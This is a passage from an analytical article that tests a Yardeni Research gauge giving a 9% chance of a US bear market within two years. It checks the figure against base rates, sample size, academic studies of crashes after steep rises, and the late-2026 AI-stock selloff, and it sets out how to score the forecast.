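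The two-year window makes a figure as low as 9% hard to reach. If a perfect trigger had appeared exactly six months before each of the 11 peaks and at no other time, removing the months in which it was present would leave 833 months. A bear market would still have started within two years of 197 of them, or 24%. The frequency would hardly have changed, because the trigger would not yet have appeared 18 months before a peak. To bring the figure down to 9%, the perfect trigger would have to appear about 18 months before every peak. A trigger that also gave false alarms would need to appear even earlier, because each false alarm removes a safe month from the count.

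Real triggers have come with much less warning than that. Even in the final year before the peak, the Baa credit spread widened in only one of the last six cases.

The 1990s boom is a useful check on the 9% figure because it is the obvious match for a bubble that has not burst. From December 1996, when Greenspan asked about irrational exuberance, to February 2000, there were 39 month-ends. The March 2000 peak came within two years of 24 of them, or 62%. Leaving out the months after the Fed began raising rates at the end of June 1999 lowers the share to 16 of 31, or 52%, which is still far above 9%. If the 19.3% fall in the summer of 1998 had been slightly larger, a bear market would have begun within two years of all 39 month-ends.

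So a sample that yields 9% must either include many calmer periods to outweigh the late 1990s or leave out most of those years. One way to produce such a sample is to give valuation little weight. An analyst who looked mainly for calm credit and rising profits would include many months from the 1950s, the mid-1980s and the early 2010s, when shares were much cheaper relative to past profits. Those months would lower the frequency, but they are a poor basis for judging a bubble.

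The definition of a trigger could have the same effect. If the firm chose its triggers by studying what happened before past bear markets, then excluding the months with triggers also excludes many of the months before bear markets. A low frequency in the remaining months would be partly a result of the method. This is a form of look-ahead bias, and the figure would be low even if the triggers could not predict the next bear market.

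The 30% chance that Yardeni gave a "bearish outcome" is another reason for doubt. If every bear market counts as a bearish outcome, the 9% means that only three in ten bearish outcomes would include a bear market within two years. Yet he wrote in September that the higher odds reflected a greater risk of a downturn over the next three to six months, well within the meter's two-year window.

Without a list of the cases, nobody outside the firm can tell how much of the gap between 9% and 25% is a real difference in risk. The arithmetic of the perfect trigger suggests that selection explains a good part of the gap.

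### One case in eleven, or nine in a hundred

The 9% figure could be one case in 11, which is the smallest possible sample, or two in 22, nine in 100, or another combination. The table shows how strong the evidence from each would be if the cases were independent. The 95% interval is the range of true rates reasonably consistent with the count. The last column gives the probability of a count that low or lower if the true rate were 25%, the base rate.

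| Bear markets among similar cases | 95% interval | Probability of so few if the true rate is 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 11 | 0.2% to 41% | 20% |
| 2 in 22 | 1% to 29% | 6% |
| 9 in 100 | 4% to 16% | Below 0.01% |

The upper end of the interval is 41% because, if the true rate were that high, a sample of 11 would contain one bear market or none only about 2.5% of the time. Any higher rate is hard to reconcile with the observed count of one. The base rate of 25% is well inside the interval. At that rate, a sample of 11 would contain one bear market or none about one time in five, so the count is no real evidence that the present is safer than usual.

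Nine cases in 100 would be strong evidence if all 100 were independent, but the S&P 500's history is too short to provide that many. A hundred two-year windows that don't overlap would take 200 years. The period since 1950 contains 38, and only some of those could resemble a bubble. The firm could add other countries' stock markets, but those tend to fall together, as they did in 2008, so ten countries in one year are far from ten independent cases.

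A sample of 100 would therefore almost certainly consist of months. Adjacent months are nearly the same case because their two-year windows overlap. The two years after the end of January 1998 and the two years after the end of February 1998 share 23 of their 24 months, so a bear market that starts in one window almost certainly starts in the other. A hundred consecutive months cover just over eight years and contain only four non-overlapping two-year windows.

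Suppose 100 similar months came from three booms, and nine of those months, all from the same boom, were followed by a bear market within two years. The headline figure would be 9%. But only one of the three booms ended badly, and the 95% interval for one in three runs from about 1% to 91%. The interval for nine in 100 is 4% to 16%, which is far too narrow because it treats months from the same boom as independent. An analyst can reduce this error by resampling whole booms instead of single months, but three booms provide little information whatever the method.

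Small samples can also make the risk look too high. *The Stock Market Has Done This Only Once Before* (Duprey, 2026) points to two warning signals that had appeared together only once before in 156 years, after which the S&P 500 lost nearly half its value. One fall in one case is a frequency of 100%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.5% to 100%. Two analysts looking at the same market in the same month could honestly report that similar cases led to a bear market 9% of the time and 100% of the time, because they chose different cases for comparison.

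A reader can get some use from a small sample by combining it with the base rate. For instance, a reader could count the base rate as 20 cases, five of which led to a bear market. Adding a sample of 11 cases with one bear market gives six in 31, or 19%. Adding 100 independent cases with nine bear markets instead gives 14 in 120, or 12%. The choice of 20 is arbitrary, and someone who trusts the firm's matching would use a smaller number.

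### Two studies of crashes after steep rises

Other researchers have studied how often a crash follows a steep rise in share prices and have published their samples. Their estimates range from about 10% to more than 50%.

Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2019) studied US industries from 1926 to 2014 in *Bubbles for Fama*. They looked for industries whose shares had at least doubled in two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. They also required a gain of at least 50% over five years, to exclude industries that were only recovering from an earlier collapse. They found 40 such episodes, and in 21 of them the industry's shares then fell by at least 40%, in a decline that began within two years.

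Fama was right that, on average, returns after a steep rise were not unusually low, because the industries that kept rising roughly made up for the ones that crashed. But the risk of a crash rose with the size of the gain, from about 20% after an industry had beaten the market by 50 percentage points to 53% after 100 and 80% after 150. Even in the episodes that ended in a crash, prices kept rising for about six months on average after the industry met the test, gaining another 30%.

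In *Bubble Investing* (2015), Yale economist William Goetzmann reached a calmer conclusion, finding that markets that had doubled were more likely to double again than to lose half their value. He used data on about 40 national stock markets going back to 1900 and defined a crash as the loss of at least half of a market's value. Markets that had doubled within three years crashed over the next five years about 10% of the time, only slightly more often than usual. For markets that had doubled in a single year, the figure was about 15%.

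| | Greenwood, Shleifer and You | Goetzmann | Yardeni Research's meter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | US industries, 1926–2014 | About 40 national markets since 1900 | Unknown |
| Condition | Doubled in two years and beat the market by 100 points | Doubled in one or three years | Resembled October 2026 |
| Crash | Fall of at least 40% | Loss of at least half | Bear market, usually a fall of at least 20% |
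| Horizon | Two years | Five years | Two years |
| Result | 53% (21 of 40) | About 10% after a three-year doubling | 9% |

The two studies' results differ mostly because they measured different things. One industry is much more volatile than a whole market, because a national index also holds banks, food companies and utilities that may do well while technology shares collapse. A 40% fall is also more common than a 50% fall. And Goetzmann used annual data, which miss any crash that reverses before the year ends. In 1987, for example, the S&P 500 lost a third of its value but finished the year 2% higher.

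The similarity between Goetzmann's 10% and the meter's 9% is a coincidence of definitions, so his figure doesn't support the meter's. He asked how often markets lost half their value. Among the 11 American bear markets since 1950, only the one that began in 2007 was clearly that deep, though those of 1973 and 2000 came close. Counting every fall of 20% would have made his figure much higher. His study is more useful for showing that a steep rise alone is weak evidence of an approaching crash in a whole market. That makes it more believable that a market in a bubble could be no riskier than average over two years, but it doesn't show that such a market is safer than average.

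The American market as a whole did not meet his test in October 2026. The S&P 500 closed at 7,718.94 on October 14, according to Yardeni, about 78% higher than three years earlier.

AI stocks had roughly met the industry test. The group that Amundi's team tracked gained 88% in 2023 and 56% in 2024, or about 193% over the two years, which was 135 percentage points more than the S&P 500's return of about 58% including dividends. In the industry study, gains of that size were followed by a crash more than half the time. This comparison overstates the case for a crash because Amundi selected its stocks partly by how they had behaved, and an industry defined in advance would probably have gained less. By the end of 2025, the group's two-year gain had fallen to about 97%, just short of doubling.

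Greenwood and colleagues also found that crashes were more common after run-ups with high volatility, heavy share issuance and accelerating prices. AI stocks' annual gains shrank through 2025, so their prices were decelerating, but by November 2026 Lamont was counting trillions of dollars of new stock.

Forty episodes is a small sample. If they were independent, 21 in 40 would give an interval of about 36% to 68%. Several belong to the same technology boom, so the real uncertainty is greater. Even so, this study is more relevant than the meter's 9% to an investor who owns mostly AI stocks, because it measures the risk to a single hot industry.

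### What the 9% leaves out

The frequency of bear markets doesn't measure their depth. The 11 in the table had losses of 22% to 57%, with an average of about 35%. Recovering from a 22% loss takes a 28% gain, and recovering from a 57% loss takes a 133% gain. If the falls that follow bubbles tend to be deep, as in 2000, a 9% chance of losing half is worse than it sounds compared with a 25% chance of losing a fifth. The expected losses are similar, at 4.5% and 5%, but far more retirement plans could withstand the smaller fall.

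Investors most exposed to AI could lose much more than the S&P 500 does. *The AI Bubble Monitor #1* (2026), from the Washington think tank CEPR, reports that after March 2000 the S&P 500 lost almost half its value, while the Nasdaq, which held the major technology stocks, lost almost 80%. The pattern was milder in 2022, when the S&P 500 lost 25% and the Magnificent Seven lost almost 50%, according to GMO.

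There were smaller examples in October 2026. On October 14, the S&P 500 lost 1.1%, while a semiconductor stock fund lost 4.5% and a software stock fund lost 3%. Ten days later, Yardeni (2026) wrote in *US MARKETS CALL* that AI-related stocks had been "falling sharply" since mid-September, yet the S&P 500 was still up 11.4% for the year. A fund of the Magnificent Seven was up 6.2%, compared with 13.1% for a fund that holds the rest of the index.

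Losses abroad are even further from what the 9% measures. *GLOBAL MARKETS CALL* (Yardeni, 2026) reported that Asian chipmakers suffered most when investors sold AI shares worldwide in the first week of November. Real estate and consumer staples shares rose that week. Someone who owned Korean or Taiwanese chip stocks could lose heavily in a bust that never became an American bear market.

The triggers can also change after the reading. The 9% describes periods in which they had not fully emerged at the start, and in some of those periods they must have emerged later. Here is an invented example with 100 independent cases:

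| What happened to the triggers during the two years | Cases | Bear markets | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerged fully | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| Did not | 80 | 1 | 1.25% |
| All cases | 100 | 9 | 9% |

On the day of the reading, 9% is the right figure because nobody knows yet which row the present will belong to. If the triggers emerge six months later, 9% is out of date and the relevant figure is closer to 40%. If they don't emerge, 9% becomes too high.

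Those conditions were changing quickly even within October. The plunge in CoreWeave's bonds that Yardeni noted came mid-month, so a reading from October 1 would have missed it. Anyone relying on the 9% needs to know which day the firm calculated it and whether the firm has rerun the meter since.

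## Scoring the reading against events since October

By December 4, 2026, the S&P 500 had not entered a bear market. At its lowest close, it was 11.6% below its October record, and it had since regained about two-fifths of that loss. The two-year window runs until October 2028, but AI shares have already fallen far enough to test some of the reasoning behind the meter.

### From the October record to December 4

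The S&P 500 closed at a record 7,818.93 on October 6, according to Yardeni. The Nasdaq-100, which holds the 100 largest non-financial companies on the Nasdaq exchange and is mostly technology, had peaked a day earlier. Even after AI shares and bonds slumped in mid-October, the S&P 500 was only 1.3% below its record. *Economists Are Hyperventilating Over the AI Bubble* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alphabet then lost half a trillion dollars of market value in one day because its search advertising grew more slowly than investors expected. On November 2 the Nasdaq-100 entered its third correction of 2026, closing more than 10% below its peak, according to MarketWatch's *Nasdaq-100 tumbles into its third correction this year as AI worries mount* (2026).

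The next day Democrats swept Congress in the midterm elections, helped by voters' anger at new data centers. Chipmakers lose orders if local or federal politicians block construction, and on November 5 investors sold AI shares around the world. According to Yardeni, global technology shares fell 6.7% that week and telecommunications shares 7.4%, while world shares overall fell 2.5%. Energy shares fell more, by 10.4%, because investors had become less worried about war in the Middle East.

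Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on November 12. At the end of that week the S&P 500 was only 3.3% below its record. Most of the decline came over the next five trading days, when the index lost 8.6%. Yardeni blamed much of the fall in semiconductor shares on the US government's tightening of export controls on chips.

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19. *ANT's IPO Is Hot, But Stock Market Gets Cold Feet* (Yardeni, 2026) reports that the company raised $81.3 billion in the public offering, or $107.3 billion including a private sale of shares. *AI stocks are selling off after Anthropic’s record IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 1,101 points that day, or 2.19%, and that 92% of the stocks in the S&P 500 closed lower. Some investors may have sold other shares to buy Anthropic's, but the market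 lost about 14 times the $107.3 billion Anthropic raised. By Lamont's figures, the US market was worth about $77 trillion, so a 2% fall erased about $1.5 trillion.

The next day was worse: the S&P 500 fell 3.7% and Nvidia fell 14%, according to Inquisitr's *S&P 500 and Dow enter correction as AI stocks sell off* (2026). On Monday, November 23, Nvidia's board reinstated Huang. Nvidia rose 31% and the S&P 500 rose 4.7%.

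| Date in 2026 | Event | S&P 500 close | Below the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 6 | Record high | 7,818.93 | – |
| October 14 | CoreWeave's bonds plunge | 7,718.94 | 1.3% |
| November 13 | Day after Huang resigns | 7,561.67 | 3.3% |
| November 19 | Anthropic's first day of trading | About 7,180 | 8.2% |
| November 20 | Lowest close | 6,910.39 | 11.6% |
| November 23 | Nvidia reinstates Huang | 7,237.17 | 7.4% |
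| December 4 | Weak jobs report | 7,301.65 | 6.6% |

The closes for November 13 and 23 come from Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed as chip sell-off deepens* (2026) and *U.S. stocks close higher* (2026), and the last close comes from 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Closes Down 1.4% as Nasdaq Leads a Broad Tech Retreat* (2026). The November 19 figure is calculated from the next day's 3.7% fall.

The Nasdaq-100 came close to a bear market, closing 19.8% below its peak on November 20 after falling more than 20% during the day. On November 25 it was again down 20% during trading, according to 凤凰网's *纳指100逼近熊市，8.5万亿美元灰飞烟灭* (2026), a Chinese-language article relaying Bloomberg's reporting. Six chip companies accounted for more than 60% of the decline, and Nvidia alone for about 23%. But ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 11/25/2026* (2026) reported that stocks recovered most of that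 day's losses by the close. The usual rule counts closing prices, so neither the S&P 500 nor the Nasdaq-100 had entered a bear market. The Nasdaq Composite, which covers nearly every share on the exchange, closed at 22,617.73 on November 20. That would be a 20% fall only if its record was above about 28,270, and the record is not established.

### Have the missing triggers moved closer?

Long-term interest rates have hardly changed since the meter came out. The ten-year Treasury yield was 5.10% on October 15, about 5.14% on November 13 and 5.08% on December 2.

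The Fed, however, was closer to its next rate increase. On December 2 traders were almost certain of a quarter-point rise at the December 8–9 meeting, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026). That would put the policy rate between 4% and 4.25%. Inflation was the main reason. U.S. producer prices rose 6.5% in the year to October, the biggest annual increase since November 2022. The weak jobs report on December 4 gave the Fed a reason to wait, but a pause caused by a slowing economy wouldn't reassure shareholders much.

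The gap between strong and weak borrowers widened in credit markets. Oracle's credit-default-swap premium was about a third higher on December 4 than in mid-October, while investment-grade spreads barely moved during November's selloff.

Huang's resignation also exposed a risk that bond spreads don't measure directly. Some weak AI companies rely on Nvidia's loans and debt guarantees. Thomas Hayes, chairman of the investment firm Great Hill Capital, said the resignation had ended this support and called it a "short-term death blow to the industry", according to Xinhua. Huang's return 11 days later may have preserved the support. But a policy change by one supplier could still cut off a group of borrowers at once, and spreads would widen only after lenders heard about it.

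By early December the triggers were somewhat closer, mostly because of the expected Fed rate increase and the weakest AI borrowers. Anyone who thought "not fully emerged" was a fair description in October could still defend it.

The November fall counts against the meter in one respect, because elections, export controls and turmoil at one company set it off, not credit or interest rates. But the fall stopped well short of 20%, as the meter's logic predicts when most companies can still borrow easily. Neither point is strong evidence, because the rebound began with a decision by Nvidia's board. Without that decision the index might have kept falling, and a further 9.5% drop from its November 20 close would have put it in a bear market.

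### How Yardeni read the fall

Yardeni treated the selloff as a chance to buy. On November 7 he kept his year-end target for the S&P 500 at 7,900 and called the backlash against AI a "speed bump, not a roadblock". He repeated the phrase the next day in a post headlined "Air Coming Out Of AI Bubble". The phrase and the headline are consistent if the bubble can deflate slowly, as he had argued in October.

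Yardeni's best evidence was that most companies' stocks were doing fine. The equal-weight S&P 500 gives every company the same weight, so Nvidia counts no more than a small utility. Yardeni noted on November 7 that this index was still near its record, and found on November 28 that it had not fallen into a correction (a drop of at least 10%).

He could also point to low valuations. On November 20 the S&P 500's forward P/E was 16.4, the lowest since the bear market of 2022. Semiconductor companies traded at 9.4 times forward earnings and Nvidia at 8.1, so investors had evidently stopped believing the earnings forecasts. Even if Nvidia earned half of what analysts expected, buyers at that price would have paid only about 16 times earnings.

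Yardeni sided with the analysts, but he also supplied a good argument against them. In his November 28 post he wrote that analysts usually recognize recessions late, and that the forward P/E tends to fall before they cut their earnings forecasts. A plunging P/E alongside soaring forecasts is therefore what the start of a downturn could look like. He thought this time was different, because he saw no recession coming. (The post's title and its text disagree about whether investors or analysts are the "Martians" he is betting on, but only the analysts fit his targets.)

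The absence of a recession was also his reason, on November 21, for ruling out a bear market. History only partly supports this reasoning, since four of the 11 bear markets since 1950, those that began in 1961, 1966, 1987 and 2022, came without an American recession. By November 28 he allowed for one, writing that any bear market should be "relatively short and shallow", like the one in 2022. But a repeat of 2022, when the S&P 500 lost 25%, would still count as one of the meter's bad outcomes.

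He also compared the fall with the one around the 2018 midterms, which proved a good time to buy. But the S&P 500 lost 19.8% in late 2018, and an equal fall from the October 2026 record would take it to about 6,270, about 9% below its November low.

Yardeni did cut his year-end target again on November 21, to 7,500, and forecast that the index would end 2027 between 8,500 and 9,000. The rebound came on the next trading day. In *Tug-of-War* on December 1, Yardeni (2026) described the month as an "AI Panic Attack" that the fundamentals did not justify, and wrote that his firm had called the bottom on November 21. On November 28, however, he had dated that call to the evening of November 23, after the market had risen 4.7%, and the wording he quoted was only that the index "may have bottomed". The free part of the November 21 post predicts no bear market but doesn't identify a bottom. The discrepancy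 is small, but it is a good reason to write down the terms of a forecast before the outcome is known.

### Krugman, Capital Economics and Goldman Sachs

The economist Paul Krugman thought the bubble was bursting, and made his case in *Pop! Goes the Bubble* (Krugman, 2026) on the morning of November 23, a few hours before the rebound. He based it on the Buffett indicator, the total market value of American shares divided by the country's GDP, which was well above its dot-com peak before the selloff. He considered whether AI could justify such a high ratio by speeding up economic growth, though productivity was growing only slightly faster than its 20-year average. AI might also shift income from workers to the owners of companies, which would raise profits even in a slow economy.

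Krugman's main objection is that those profits may not go to today's AI leaders. Microsoft and Google earned huge sums for decades because competitors could not dislodge them. AI companies already face cheap Chinese models that do most of what the best American ones can. They could turn out like WorldCom, the telecom company that went bankrupt in 2002. This argument is stronger than the one based on the ratio, because it would hold even if AI transformed the economy.

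The Buffett indicator also has problems. Large American companies earn much of their profit from sales abroad, which are not part of US GDP. A big new listing also raises the ratio without making any existing share more expensive. SpaceX's listing alone added about $2.2 trillion to total market value, or roughly 7% of a year's GDP. Krugman admitted that he was less sure of this bubble than he had been of the housing bubble 20 years earlier. Lamont was also uncertain, putting the chance that a bubble already existed at 70%.

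Krugman also warned that the dot-com bust came in stages, with a pause after the first drop. The S&P 500 followed that pattern in 2000. It lost 11.2% between March 24 and April 14, almost the same as in the fall of 2026, and by September 1 it was within 1% of its high. It first closed 20% below its peak in March 2001. Most falls of about 11% don't lead to a 20% decline, so the resemblance shows only that a rebound is poor evidence that the danger has passed.

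James Reilly of Capital Economics wrote on November 20 that the falls in technology stocks and the S&P 500 "have further to run". He noted that investors had bought Anthropic's shares eagerly while other AI stocks tumbled, so different parts of the industry no longer moved together. Nvidia had fallen 39% and Intel 50% since October 6, according to Lichtenberg.

Another analyst's count of past cases partly supports Reilly. On November 19, the S&P 500 fell below its average price over the previous 200 days. Adam Turnquist of the brokerage LPL Financial looked at nearly 300 such drops since 1928 and found that the index was typically back above the average in four days. But when the market had already been volatile, as it was in November, a further fall of at least 10% followed 60% of the time, compared with 35% in calmer conditions. A further 10% fall from the November 19 close would have left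 the index about 17% below its record.

Reilly's September forecast of a drop from 8,250 to 6,500 in 2027 shows that whether a decline counts as a bear market depends heavily on where it starts. The index never got near 8,250 in the fall of 2026. If it now dropped to 6,500 without first setting a new record, it would be down 16.9%, which is not a bear market, even though Reilly would have predicted the level correctly.

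Goldman Sachs was the most optimistic of the three. On November 17 a team under its chief US equity strategist, Ben Snider, forecast that the S&P 500 would reach 8,700 by the end of 2027, driven mostly by rising earnings. That is 19% above the December 4 close. The target would not require an unusually high valuation. Analysts expected $427.70 of profit per index share in 2027, and if they expected 10% more for 2028, 8,700 would be about 18.5 times forward earnings, which is below the ten-year average.

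The weak point is earnings, since Goldman's own strategists estimate that the AI investment boom has lifted the S&P 500's profits 25% above trend. A return to trend would cut profits by a fifth (from 125 to 100), and share prices would also fall by a fifth if investors still paid the same multiple of earnings. The index would then drop from its December 4 close to about 5,840, a quarter below its record. Goldman and Krugman therefore disagree mainly about whether the extra profits will last, which no one can judge from two months of share prices.

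### What would count as a burst?

Because the 9% is about the whole S&P 500, an AI bust might not register. Technology and communication services made up 44.9% of the S&P 500 in October 2025. Suppose those two sectors lost 40% and everything else stayed flat:

0.449 × 40% ≈ 18%

That falls short of a bear market, but if the other companies lost 4%, the index would be down about 20.2%, which would qualify. If the bust instead took two years and the other companies gained 10% a year, the index would lose about 6%.

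In late October, Yardeni was most worried about war in the Middle East pushing oil above $120 a barrel. If that caused a bear market while AI profits held up, the 9% forecast would score badly even though no AI bubble had burst.

Judging the bubble itself requires a separate test, with its terms fixed in advance. Under a reasonable test, the bubble would have burst if a named list of AI stocks fell at least 40% from its peak and was still down that much a year later, and if analysts had also cut their profit forecasts for those companies. Greenwood, Shleifer and You used the same 40% threshold for industries. The one-year condition would exclude panics like the one in Nvidia's shares, and the profit condition would exclude a fall caused only by higher interest rates.

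The list has to be fixed because different lists give very different results. The AI skeptic Gary Marcus calculated on November 20 that AI stocks had lost more than half their value in five months, while the Nasdaq-100 had lost about a fifth since early October. By the test above, the bubble had not burst by December 4, because too little time had passed and profit forecasts were still rising.

### Scoring the 9% in October 2028

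The scorer should settle the rules now. The simplest rule is to count a bear market if the S&P 500 closes at least 20% below its highest earlier close on any day from the meter's release until the same date in October 2028. Dating a bear market from its peak would cause trouble, because if the index falls 20% in 2027 without first passing its October 6, 2026 record, the bear market will have begun on that date, possibly before the meter came out.

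With the record at 7,818.93, a bear market would require a close of 6,255 or lower. That threshold rises with every new high. If Goldman is right and the index reaches 8,700, a later fall to 6,960 would be a bear market, even though 6,960 is above the November low.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950 for weather forecasts, is the squared gap between a forecast and what happened:

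Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if a bear market comes and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. The table compares the meter's 9% with the 25% base rate and with a forecast of 50%, which requires no knowledge.

| Forecast | Score if a bear market comes | Score if none comes |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 0.828 | 0.008 |
| 25% | 0.563 | 0.063 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The 9% forecast scores 0.266 worse than the 25% forecast if a bear market comes and 0.054 better if none does. It is therefore the better forecast, on average, only if the true chance is below 17%, halfway between the two.

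One result can't show whether the true chance of a bear market is above or below 17%. If it is 25%, the meter is badly wrong but still scores better than the base rate three times out of four, whenever there is no bear market. If the meter is exactly right, it still scores worse than the base rate 9% of the time.

Suppose a reader starts out thinking that 9% and 25% are equally likely to be the true chance of a bear market by October 2028. If none comes, the probability that 9% was right rises from 50% to 0.91 ÷ (0.91 + 0.75), or about 55%. If one does come, it falls to 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.25), or about 26%. A bear market would therefore be real evidence against the meter, though far from proof, but the reader would learn almost nothing from two years without one.

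More forecasts would help, but slowly. If Yardeni Research gave a 9% chance in each of 20 separate two-year periods and the true rate was 25%, the meter would still beat the base rate more than a fifth of the time. That test would take 40 years. Monthly readings would not shorten it much, because the periods they cover overlap.
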